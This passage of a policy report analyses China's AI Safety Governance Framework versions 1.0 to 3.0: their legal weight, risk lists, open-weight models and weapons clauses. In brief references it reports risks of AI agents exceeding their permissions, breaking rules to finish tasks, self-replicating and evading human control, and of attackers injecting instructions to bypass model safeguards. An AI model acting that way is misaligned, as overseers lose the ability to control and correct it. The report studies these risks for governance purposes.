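# Frontier and loss-of-control risks in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and safety standards

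## What is the AI Safety Governance Framework, and what legal weight does it have?

The AI Safety Governance Framework (人工智能安全治理框架) is an official Chinese document on the risks of artificial intelligence and how to reduce them. The country's cybersecurity standards committee published it in September 2024 and has revised it every September since. It covers biased training data, leaked personal information, job losses, AI help with building weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Companies are not required to follow it, but foreign researchers read it closely because so many of China's AI specialists contributed to it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the second version as a guide to how the country's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk, and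 as a possible preview of future standards and regulations.

### The committee and the regulator

The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), is formally part of China's standards system. The Standardization Administration of China, the government body in charge of national standards, set it up (Xinhua, 2024, *China releases security governance framework concerning AI*). It ordinarily drafts technical standards for cybersecurity and, increasingly, for AI.

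In practice the committee, TC260, takes its direction from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Sheehan and Singer describe TC260 as an organisation under the CAC, which they call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC is also the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, a Communist Party body. Under that name it helped the industry ministry, MIIT, issue the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), a guide to how China should draw up AI standards.

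The CAC can write binding rules, but it works through a standards committee on the framework. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary on the second version, suggests that the CAC grew cautious about new binding law after its rules on generative AI, and that the yearly framework lets it keep its influence in the meantime. Sheehan and Singer add that officials and technologists can write standards together and revise them quickly, without the burden of new regulation.

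### Three versions

TC260 released Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024, Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during the CAC's annual China Cybersecurity Week. It released Framework 1.0 in Guangzhou. According to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), it released Framework 3.0 at the week's opening ceremony in Jinan.

TC260 led the work on 1.0 and collected views from across the AI community. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, organised 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements, alongside research laboratories, universities and technical bodies close to the government. TC260 organised 3.0. The official notice, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the institutes involved, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology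 centre. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean commentary, counts 26 participating organisations. The CAC guided the text, and companies that build the systems it covers helped write at least version 2.0.

Sheehan and Singer conclude that TC260 wrote the framework mainly for a domestic audience. The CAC presented 2.0 at a domestic event, a week before a United Nations meeting at which China promoted a different initiative, and TC260 had by then already used 1.0 to plan Chinese standards. TC260 may also have had foreign readers in mind, since the stated purpose of 1.0 is to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023, and every version has come with an official English text.

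### The common plan

All three versions cover, in order, principles, a classification of risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures, and guidelines for people who build or use AI.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) sets out four short, general principles: tolerance for innovation with prudence about safety, quick adjustment to new risks, a combination of technology and management, and international cooperation. Version 2.0 added a fifth, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Development is a high priority throughout. Even TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), with the prevention of safety risks as the starting point and the goal.

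The framework sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology, such as a model inventing facts. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in use. Derivative risks are wider effects on society, including escape from human control. Framework 1.0 has only the first two classes, although Geopolitechs attributes all three to it. Version 2.0 added derivative risks, as SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

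The next part of the document gives remedies for the classified risks, roughly one by one. For example, in version 1.0 TC260 lists among the inherent risks the danger that foreign export restrictions cut off chips, software and tools. The corresponding countermeasure is to consider supply-chain security when choosing chips, software and data sources, and to track and fix their vulnerabilities. The governance measures that follow are institutional rather than technical, and cover laws, assessment systems, traceability and cooperation between agencies.

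Most of the growth has been in the last part and the appendices. In version 1.0, TC260 addressed its guidelines to model developers, service providers, users in key areas and the general public. Since version 2.0, it has arranged them by stage in a system's life, from research through deployment and operation to use. Version 2.0 also introduced a scheme for grading risks on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", according to where people apply the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 adds an appendix on managing the risks of agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools. In the preface, TC260 attributes the change of emphasis to the technology's move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". In the English texts, the final set of guidelines in version 1.0 starts on page 26, while version 3.0 is about 80 pages long.

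### What "safety" covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators have never settled on one. TC260 uses "safety" in its own English title, but the first version of the framework has a heading "Safety and security risks". In English, Xinhua called the same document a "security governance framework", as did the law firm Haynes Boone in Mark (2024), *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*. The Chinese title of a July 2025 industry pledge uses *anquan* once, but the official English title, reproduced in IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025), translates it as "Security and Safety".

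*Anquan* can refer to a stolen database, a politically forbidden answer, a robot that injures a worker or an AI system nobody can switch off. A Chinese company's statement that it has done an *anquan* assessment of its model therefore does not, on its own, show which of these problems it checked for.

In Chinese AI regulation, "safety" most often refers to content security, which means keeping AI output free of illegal, politically forbidden or otherwise harmful material. In version 1.0 of the Framework, TC260 describes the danger as false information, discrimination, leaks of private data and threats to national and "ideological" security. Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has been the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far.

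Severe risks here are the use of AI to make weapons that could kill very many people, large-scale cyberattack by AI, and loss of human control over AI. In its strong sense, loss of control (*shikong*, 失控) means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Chinese drafters also use the word for much smaller events, so the word alone is weak evidence of which danger they had in mind. Version 1.0 lists "loss of control" alongside malfunctions such as degraded performance and service interruptions, in a passage about fields such as self-driving and medical diagnosis. An agent that oversteps its task may also count as out of control. TC260 covers the graver danger, AI that tries to seize control from humans, in a separate clause, whose English heading uses the phrase "becoming uncontrollable" instead.

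A dangerous-capability assessment tests whether a model could cause mass harm or help a person cause it. A content test on the same subject checks that the model refuses a forbidden question. The capability assessment measures how much the model could contribute if that refusal failed or someone removed it, as users can do with an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify). A model can therefore pass a content test and still have dangerous capabilities.

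### The ladder of Chinese instruments

Chinese authorities steer technology through many kinds of document, which are easy to confuse in translation. The table lists those that matter for AI safety, ordered roughly by the rank of the body responsible for them.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Law | The National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Departmental rule | A ministry or an agency such as the CAC | Binding, within the limits of higher law |
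| Policy opinion | One or more ministries or Party bodies | Directs officials and signals to companies; a penalty needs a law or rule behind it |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | The State Council, or a body it authorises | Binding |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | The national standards authorities | Voluntary, unless a rule relies on it |
| Guidance document (GB/Z) | The national standards authorities | Guidance only |
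| TC260 technical document | The committee | None of its own |

A document's rank does not exactly match its binding force. A mandatory standard binds a company more tightly than a policy opinion does, even if several ministries issued the opinion jointly.

The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) distinguishes mandatory standards from recommended ones. Under Article 10, the authorities may set mandatory national standards for purposes such as protecting health, life and property, national security and the environment. Article 25 prohibits making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails to meet a mandatory standard. A company that violates this faces civil liability, an entry in its credit record and, if the conduct amounts to a crime, prosecution. Under Article 2, the state only "encourages" the adoption of recommended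 standards.

Voluntary standards can still become binding. Article 27 requires companies to announce which standards they apply and to make products and services that meet them. If the products or services fall short, Article 36 makes the company civilly liable. A regulator can also make a recommended standard part of a compulsory procedure, as the CAC does with the filing (*bei'an*, 备案) that certain public generative AI services must complete.

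Recent AI documents illustrate most of these levels of legal weight. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. A mandatory standard for agent safety is being drafted, and an expert cited in The Standard's news report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* believes it would be the first of its kind in the world. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, is a recommended standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. In a note accompanying its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts how far anyone can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given the cutthroat competition among Chinese developers. GB/Z 185-2026,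 on the identity of agents, is a guidance document.

### Where the framework stands

The framework is at the lowest level of legal authority. The CAC called version 2.0 a "technical document" of TC260 in its announcement, according to Geopolitechs' English translation. The cover of version 3.0 has the committee's name and a date but no standard number.

The framework has no standard number because TC260 published it in its own name and the national standards authorities have not adopted it. Under Article 16 of the Standardization Law, a technical committee drafts and examines standards but does not issue them. The national standards authorities would have to adopt the framework for it to become a recommended standard, and the State Council or a body acting for it would have to approve it as a mandatory one. The duties that follow when a company announces a standard also do not seem to apply,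 since the framework does not fall into any category of standard in the law.

Mark describes version 1.0 as non-binding but helpful, and Sheehan and Singer write that 2.0 "is not a binding regulatory document". They compare it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which is also guidance without regulatory force, but say China's system is likely to turn guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The risk grades are an early example. Ten days after publishing 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading AI risks.

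Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the Institute for AI Law of China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the framework has some weight even before that happens. After the release of 3.0, state television asked him how a document that is not compulsory can change what companies do (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He agreed that it is not compulsory, but called it a "ruler" (标尺) that regulators can measure a company against, so the company had better meet it first. He also expected firms that follow it voluntarily to win more trust from consumers.

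This is plausible because companies need the CAC's goodwill to get permission to operate, so the Framework can matter even though it is non-binding. But this is one legal scholar's reading of the document, and even if regulators can choose to measure companies against the Framework, that does not legally require companies to meet it. A developer cannot know in advance which of the many recommendations an official might apply, how strictly, or with what consequence.

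The framework's wording can make it seem binding. The English version often uses "should" in its countermeasures. For example, secure development standards "should be established" and training data "should be strictly selected". Such sentences might create duties in a higher-ranking legal instrument, but in a technical document they remain advice, even when they concern grave dangers.

Whether a Chinese AI safety document names a risk and whether anyone must test for that risk are separate questions. In September 2024, for example, TC260 listed self-replication, in which an AI system makes a working copy of itself without human help, as a risk, but that clause did not require developers to check whether their models could do it. Outside commentary tends to miss this distinction and treat a new clause about weapons or runaway AI as a new safety requirement.

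## Do the framework's risk lists go beyond content security?

Yes, and they have since the first version. Framework 1.0 lists 26 risks, of which about six mainly concern what AI systems generate or how they affect people's beliefs. Most of the others are ordinary engineering problems, such as badly labelled training data or insecure software. The few severe risks are AI-enabled cyberattack, help with weapons, and AI that escapes human control. But a risk's presence on the list is weak evidence of how much it matters to TC260.

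### How the classification changed

In version 1.0, TC260 grouped 13 inherent risks by whether they come from models and algorithms, data, or AI systems. It grouped another 13 application risks by whether the harm occurs in cyberspace, in the real world, in people's thinking ("cognitive" risks) or in ethics. Some of these groups combine very different risks. The cyberspace group includes cyberattacks, false information, and office staff typing business secrets into a chatbot. AI becoming uncontrollable is the last of the ethical risks, after discrimination and changing views on employment and fertility.

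Version 2.0 added a class of derivative risks that includes effects on employment and ethics, as Wen Yuheng told CCTV News. Loss of human control also fits more naturally in this class, among the wider consequences of the technology. Besides adding risks, the revision moved from a static list to a method for managing AI throughout its life cycle, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025).

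In version 3.0, TC260 rearranged the application risks and gave separate headings to agents, embodied AI and attacks on network security. Version 1.0 does not mention agents. Version 3.0 lists four risks specific to agents: misused identities and permissions, faulty planning, hijacked or poisoned tools, and corrupted or stolen memory. It also lists four for embodied AI, which acts through a physical body such as a robot or vehicle: sensors that misread their surroundings, actions that injure people or damage property, harmful relationships between people and machines, and failures that spread through a group of machines.

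Wen explains the new headings by saying that people used to carry their real-world behaviour into the digital world, whereas an agent's digital actions can now affect the physical world. That is a good reason to treat agents and robots separately from chatbots, although many of the underlying faults are familiar. For example, a warehouse robot may hit someone because of a hallucinated decision, a bad sensor reading or a broken part.

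TC260 also expanded the list of inherent risks from 13 to 17. The number of data risks grew most, from four to seven. Some additions cover new subjects, such as synthetic data, which AI systems generate and developers use for training. If developers control its quality poorly, errors accumulate and the next model gets worse. Other additions come from splitting existing clauses. Version 3.0 has separate clauses for improper content and deliberate poisoning in training data, which version 1.0 covers in one clause.

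### Sorting the risks into five groups

The table below sorts the risks by subject. The sorting and counts are this report's, not TC260's. Each lettered clause counts once, in the group that fits its main subject rather than its heading.

- "Content and values" covers illegal, false, biased or manipulative material, and training data that leads to it.
- "Ordinary technical and data flaws" covers malfunctions, leaks and attacks on the AI system itself.
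- "Social and economic effects" covers changes in work, equality and human relationships.
- "Misuse for mass harm" covers people who use AI for weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism.
- "Autonomy and loss of control" covers systems that act outside their instructions or authority.

Cut-offs in the supply of chips and software do not fit any group well, but they count as technical flaws here because TC260 lists them among the inherent risks.

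The count covers all of version 1.0 and 28 clauses of version 3.0: the inherent risks, the risks of agents and embodied AI, and the first three risks under network security. It leaves out version 2.0, as well as the remaining application risks and the derivative risks of version 3.0.

| Group | 1.0: inherent | 1.0: application | 3.0: inherent | 3.0: agents, embodied AI and network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
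| Content and values | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ordinary technical and data flaws | 11 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Social and economic effects | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Misuse for mass harm | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 13 | 13 | 17 | 11 |

Only the two columns of inherent risks compare complete lists. In them, content stays at two clauses, technical flaws rise from 11 to 14, and autonomy appears for the first time, in a clause on models that break rules to finish a task. The last column shows zero for content, but OhmyNews found that other parts of version 3.0 cover cognitive warfare, illegal information that threatens ideological security, and "information cocoons", which form when personalised services show people more and more of what they already like.

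Other readers could sort some clauses differently. The clause on crime in version 1.0 covers terrorism, gambling and drugs, and it counts as misuse for mass harm only because of the terrorism. Two of the four autonomy risks in version 3.0 concern agents that exceed their permissions or stray from their task, which may happen because of careless management of passwords and access rights or an attacker's interference. A stricter reader would call both risks technical flaws, leaving only two autonomy risks in the counted part of version 3.0. But no reasonable sorting would make content the majority of the risks in version 1.0.

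The count may also understate how much the framework covers content, because TC260 mentions content inside technical clauses. In version 3.0, for instance, TC260 describes attackers who insert malicious instructions to bypass a model's safeguards, causing it to output illegal information. The same method could extract help with a cyberattack, but TC260 gives only the content example in that clause.

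### AI-enabled cyberattack

Version 1.0 covers cyberattacks by people using AI twice. In the clause on cyberspace, TC260 describes how AI can help someone carry out familiar kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code, sending phishing emails, scanning networks and tricking people into giving up access. Attacks then take less skill, and defence becomes harder.

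The other mention is in a clause on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Alongside nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, TC260 lists cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities in a wide range of targets. So in 2024 the committee was already considering cyber threats far more serious than better phishing emails.

In version 3.0, TC260 gives the subject its own heading and starts with the spread of cyberattack capability (网络攻击能力扩散). Attackers can now carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and may even build and spread autonomous cyber weapons. TC260 expects attacks to become larger, more persistent and harder to notice. Version 1.0 describes attackers who use AI to speed up particular steps, whereas in version 3.0 they may only have to state the goal, so many more people could become capable of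 a serious attack.

The next clause covers lagging cyber defences (网络防御能力滞后). Many conventional defences compare files or network traffic with fixed rules and samples of known attacks. AI makes it easier to change an attack while it is under way, so that it no longer matches those rules or samples. TC260 writes that such defences risk "structural failure" (结构性失效), meaning that adding more rules or samples may not be enough.

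In a 2026 Legal Daily commentary, *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, Zhao Jingwu points out that an agent can scan for vulnerabilities, try passwords and write phishing emails without tiring. This widens the gap between attackers and defenders, because the cost of an attack falls sharply while defenders still depend on human staff. He adds that agents can impersonate people and contact targets in bulk, and that existing protections cannot fully prevent this.

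TC260 may be too pessimistic about defence in general. A model that finds a vulnerability for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, who can then fix it. TC260's warning applies best to defences that rely on fixed rules and to organisations that are slow to install patches. Much depends on whether attackers or defenders get the most capable models first.

That seems to be part of the worry, since TC260 adds in the same clause that the uneven development of AI will upset the balance of capabilities in cyberspace. TC260 does not name a country, but the state security minister, Chen Yixin, was more specific in an essay that appeared the day before version 3.0. According to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, he cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that attack and defence were entering a stage of fully automated operations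 and AI fighting AI. He also warned of serious danger to China's critical information infrastructure.

Wang Lihong, deputy head of the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau at the CAC, China's internet regulator, made a similar point on 1 September 2026, saying that frontier models' ability to find vulnerabilities had overturned the traditional logic of defence. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she listed this as the second of five major challenges. Version 3.0 also has a clause on agents that start attacks without a human attacker, a problem of control rather than misuse.

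### Open-weight and closed models

People who want to misuse a model must first get past its safeguards, and how hard that is depends partly on how the developer released it. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and gives users access through its own service, so it can watch for misuse, block an account or change the safeguards for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer can do none of this once users have their own copies.

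TC260 covers both kinds in one clause of version 3.0, headed "unreliable safety mechanisms" (安全机制不可靠). The clause first describes a weakness both kinds share, which is that developers may not train a model well enough for it to learn safety rules. It then lists faults for each kind.

| Type of model | Faults that TC260 lists |
|---|---|
| Closed | The company designs the safety rules alone; the rules are opaque; outsiders struggle to audit them; users cannot adjust them; the safeguards distinguish poorly between situations |
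| Open | Others may remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards; nobody can update and repair every copy |

TC260 lists more faults for closed models than for open ones, but for severe risks the two faults of open models are worse. Suppose a developer discovers that its open-weight model gives real help to people planning cyberattacks. It can publish a repaired version, but everyone who downloaded the old one still has it, and an attacker has no reason to switch. The developer of a closed model can usually fix the problem for all its users at once, provided nobody has stolen the parameters.

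The criticism of closed models still has some merit. Outsiders who cannot check a company's safeguards have to take its word that the safeguards work. Independent researchers can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly and may find dangers that the developer missed. This is a reason to give outsiders more access to closed models, but nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model once it is released.

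In the clause, TC260 faults closed models because users cannot adjust the safety rules to their needs, yet the freedom to adjust them is close to what makes open models dangerous. A hospital might reasonably want a model that discusses drug doses more freely, but the same access could let someone else remove a safeguard against weapons questions. TC260 does not explain in the clause how a developer could allow the first and prevent the second.

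The framework also does not link open models to cyberattack. It lists them among the inherent flaws, and its clauses on attack capability and lagging defence do not mention them. Readers have to infer that a capable open-weight model could spread attack skills in a way that is very hard to reverse.

TC260 did add restrictions on users. The CCTV News interviewer said that version 3.0 names prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models, and called these rules "red lines". Asked whether such rules would hold back innovation, Wen favoured a "dynamic balance", with stricter measures where the risk is higher. That approach is harder to apply to open-weight models, because a developer cannot tighten the safeguards on copies it has already released. Prohibitions may guide companies that want to stay on good terms with regulators, but will do little to stop a criminal with a private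 copy.

TC260 states the weaknesses of open models plainly, even though China has commercial and political reasons to keep releasing them. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* notes that Chinese developers increasingly promote open-weight models, while Anthropic and OpenAI keep the parameters of their leading models private. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended sharing AI technology under open-source terms to strengthen the supply chain. Chen's essay lists "closed-source ecosystems" among the ways some countries restrict the technological progress of others.

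### Ideology and export controls

The framework lists severe risks alongside items that foreign readers may not expect in a safety document. One is ideological security, which in China includes protecting the political system from hostile or forbidden ideas. Another is cognitive warfare, a term TC260 uses in version 1.0 for fake news and extremist material, interference in other countries' affairs, and networks of automated accounts that influence public discussion.

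Version 3.0 also keeps foreign export controls on the risk list. TC260 again blames "certain countries" for disrupting the supply chain, and adds services to the chips, software and tools that China could lose. It still classes this as an inherent risk, although the cause is foreign government policy rather than a flaw in the technology. A chip shortage could make an AI service unreliable, but export controls are mainly a trade and security dispute.

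Officials use the same language outside the framework. Wang's fifth challenge was "technological hegemony", which, according to Global Times, covers export controls and the use of training data to promote a country's own values. She also accused some countries of producing misleading test reports to discredit other countries' models. If Chinese regulators see foreign safety tests this way, they may distrust even an accurate finding that a Chinese model is dangerous.

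An OhmyNews commentary argues that these items reveal a basic difference between the United States, which sees AI risk as technology escaping human control, and China, which sees it as technology escaping the order of state and society. It also cites an appendix of version 3.0 that lists respect for national sovereignty and the right not to be forced to take sides among the principles of trustworthy AI.

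Version 3.0 contains both kinds of concern, so the contrast is too neat. The commentary itself says that TC260's list includes all the catastrophic risks discussed in the United States. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks. He sees the difference in "how risks are framed and prioritised", Outlook India reports.

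### Does a longer list mean a higher priority?

The counts are weak evidence of TC260's priorities because they depend heavily on how the drafters divided their material. Taken at face value, they would suggest that TC260 cares most about technical flaws, much less about content, and very little about mass harm. But in version 1.0, nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, missiles and cyber weapons share one clause, while explainability and robustness have a clause each. TC260 presumably does not consider an unexplained output as serious as all those weapons together.

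A subject with few clauses in the framework can still be the most heavily regulated by law. Content is the clearest example. It takes up less than a quarter of the risk list in version 1.0, yet Sheehan and Singer judge that control of politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules.

TC260 also named a risk without offering a remedy that addresses it. Version 1.0 ends with a table that matches each risk to its countermeasures. For the use of AI in cyberattacks, the table lists only one technical measure, a mechanism that prevents tampering with a model so that its outputs stay reliable. This protects the AI system from attackers, but it doesn't protect people from someone who uses an intact model to attack them. The clause on cyber weapons has more suitable measures, including the removal of features that people might abuse.

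The prominence of a risk in version 3.0 is probably better evidence of the drafters' priorities than the amount of text about it. The preface warns about automated cyberattack, digital risks that spread into the physical world, and AI that improves itself faster than people can foresee or control, but it does not single out harmful content. TC260 also added special boxes on models that evade human control and on attacks that AI systems carry out themselves, with examples from tests and industry reports. These choices suggest that the drafters wanted readers to notice autonomy and cyberattack in 2026, even though technical flaws still make up most of the inherent risks.

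But the framework does not set priorities for the whole Chinese state. Chen put political security first among his six risks and cyberattack second. In HK01's summary, none of the six is AI escaping human control. A state security minister naturally starts with hostile forces and secrets, while a standards committee starts with faults in systems. Wang used yet another order, putting technical weaknesses first and including harmful content in her fourth challenge, on misuse.

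What people have to do about a risk shows its priority more clearly, and even the drafters see gaps in these requirements. Wang Zhiwei is a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, which helped draft version 3.0. In *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another CCTV News report, he said that China urgently needs regular specialist testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. The framework lists all three problems.

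## How does the framework treat help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

TC260 has listed help with weapons of mass destruction as a risk since the first version of the framework. In version 1.0, the committee worried that AI would lower the skill people need to make such weapons. In version 2.0, it shifted its focus to the weapons knowledge that models pick up in training or find by searching. One of its main remedies, keeping sensitive data out of training, has almost the same wording in both versions. Version 1.0 has no test of how much a model could help someone build a weapon.

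### Version 1.0: less skill needed

Clause 3.2.2(c) of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) covers the misuse of "dual-use items and technologies". TC260 classifies this as an application risk, among real-world harms that also include accidents in fields such as self-driving and the use of AI in ordinary crime. It warns of AI "greatly reducing the capability requirements for non-experts" to design, synthesize, acquire or use nuclear, biological or chemical weapons or missiles.

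TC260's concern is therefore that AI could make up for a user's lack of training. It does not single out any group, though it mentions terrorism in the preceding clause, on crime. It attributes the weapons danger to "improper use or abuse", which is presumably why it classifies the danger as an application risk rather than a flaw in the model.

The four steps call for very different kinds of help. A chatbot can explain a design, but synthesis takes practical skill, and acquiring a pathogen or a chemical means finding a source for it. TC260 does not discuss these differences or the differences between the weapons. A nuclear weapon needs material that no chatbot can supply. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Western AI executives and biosecurity experts are more worried about biology, which they think may be the next field to need protection after cybersecurity.

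### Version 2.0: knowledge in the model and in search results

TC260 reworked this risk in version 2.0 of the framework in 2025. Sheehan and Singer quote a passage from that version that warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to missiles and to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. "Loss of control" here refers to the knowledge and capabilities rather than to an AI system. TC260 adds that "extremist groups and terrorists" may obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation.

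In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a collection of documents or the web for passages related to a question and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. The model can therefore explain material that was not in its training data. The system could gather scattered information for someone planning an attack, put it in order and explain the difficult parts.

Version 1.0 describes dangerous users as people who lack skill, while the quoted passage from version 2.0 describes them as people with a violent purpose. Some groups fit both descriptions. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants using several AI tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for tasks such as designing explosive devices. This is evidence that terrorists already use chatbots for weapons engineering, but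 not that chatbots have brought them close to a weapon of mass destruction.

In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy also names terrorist organisations and transnational criminal groups as possible abusers of frontier AI. The centre had discussed the problem with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich that February.

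The more important change is that a developer has a problem if its model contains weapons knowledge, even before anyone misuses the product. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge. They also cite Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, who considers the attention to extreme risks, including AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, one of the most important updates in version 2.0. They discuss the passage under catastrophic risks, but do not report which of the framework's three classes TC260 put it in.

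### Version 3.0: an open question

This comparison does not establish whether version 3.0 keeps, sharpens or drops the weapons clause, because it does not cover the last four or so pages of application risks or the countermeasures that follow them. TC260 does not mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons in the preface, the principles, the inherent risks, or the clauses on agents, embodied AI and cyberattack capability. But version 1.0 listed the weapons clause as an application risk, so the clause may well be in the pages not covered here.

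The opening principles offer some indirect evidence of a weapons clause. TC260 calls for active study of consensus norms on "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. It also promises timely measures against risks to human survival and development, whereas the matching principle in version 1.0 mentions only national security, the public interest and individual rights. Both passages could cover mass-casualty weapons, but they could also cover AI that escapes human control. The OhmyNews commentary claims that version 3.0 includes every catastrophic risk discussed in the United States, which also suggests a weapons clause, but it does not quote one.

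In a clause on data handling in version 3.0, TC260 writes that knowledge and sensitive information from the training data lie hidden in a model's parameters, and that leading questions or attacks may draw them out if the model has not "forgotten" them. TC260's stated concern there is leaked data and personal information, but a persistent user could extract weapons knowledge in the same way.

### Why missiles and not radiological weapons

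Western discussions usually refer to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Chinese category, 核生化导, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. The two are easy to confuse. Sheehan and Singer, for example, use "CBRN" for the risk in version 2.0, although the passage they quote lists missiles and not radiological weapons.

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type is the "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives. A missile is a means of delivery that can carry a nuclear, biological, chemical or conventional weapon.

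The Chinese wording probably comes from export control. The heading of the version 1.0 clause uses "dual-use items and technologies", a standard export-control phrase. Governments that try to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction also restrict missile technology, because missiles can deliver those weapons. TC260's countermeasures also refer to "end use", a term from the same field, where exporters have to consider what a buyer will do with the goods. TC260 does not explain its choice, but it seems to have adopted an existing category instead of asking which weapons AI makes easier to build.

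The difference is unlikely to matter much if developers treat the list as examples, since TC260's countermeasures introduce the weapons with "such as". A developer that used the list as a checklist could overlook dirty bombs, which Western companies do consider. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) notes that Anthropic wanted applicants for a policy job on chemical weapons and explosives to have working knowledge of radiological devices.

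### The countermeasures

Four technical measures in version 1.0 bear on weapons:

- Exclude sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles from the training data.
- Comply with export controls when providing models and algorithms abroad.
- Limit services according to how people actually use them, and remove features that users might abuse.
- Improve the tracing of end use, to prevent applications such as the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction.

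TC260 sets no test or threshold for any of these measures, although export-control rules may have thresholds of their own. The introduction to the technical measures assigns them all to developers, service providers and system users together, rather than assigning any of them to a particular body.

Excluding data is the most concrete of the four, but TC260 does not define "sensitive". Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on its models, told The Irish Times that the information needed for a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. A filter broad enough to remove everything that could help an attacker would therefore make a model less useful for medicine. A developer also would not know from the filtering alone what its model could do, because the model may piece together an answer from ordinary chemistry and biology texts.

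Sheehan and Singer quote almost the same measure from version 2.0, where it fits the risk less well. If training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, no filter can exclude all of it. Filtering training data also doesn't prevent the system from finding documents later through search. To address this, a provider would have to control which sources the system can search, check its answers or watch for suspicious users. Sheehan and Singer present data exclusion as only one of the measures against the risk, so version 2.0 may cover search elsewhere.

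Limits on services and end-use tracing could help here, because both apply while people are using the system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for example, vet users before giving them access to advanced capabilities and monitor how accounts behave, according to The Irish Times. But these measures depend on the company running the service, so they do not work for downloaded copies of open-weight models.

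TC260 recognised part of this problem in version 2.0, warning that open-source foundation models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". The remedy that Sheehan and Singer quote, and find unsatisfying, is stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. This assessment concerns defects that pass from one model to another, but a criminal can retrain a model on weapons material even if the original has no defects.

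In Version 1.0, TC260 also asks for output verification to prevent discrimination and for technical means of identifying untruthful or inaccurate output. It includes no similar check for the weapons risk, so a developer that followed these measures literally would look for weapons material only in the training data.

The governance measures in version 1.0 come closer to requiring tests. TC260 proposes a testing and assessment system based on risk levels, and registration for AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold". It gives no figure for the threshold, which does not measure weapons knowledge. A specialised biology model could matter more for weapons risk than a much larger general chatbot.

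*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey of Western practice published by the research organisation GovAI in August 2026, covers five kinds of safeguard against CBRN misuse and cyberattack. To make the gaps clearer, the table matches these safeguards with the weapons measures in version 1.0.

| Safeguard in GovAI's survey | Closest weapons measure in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
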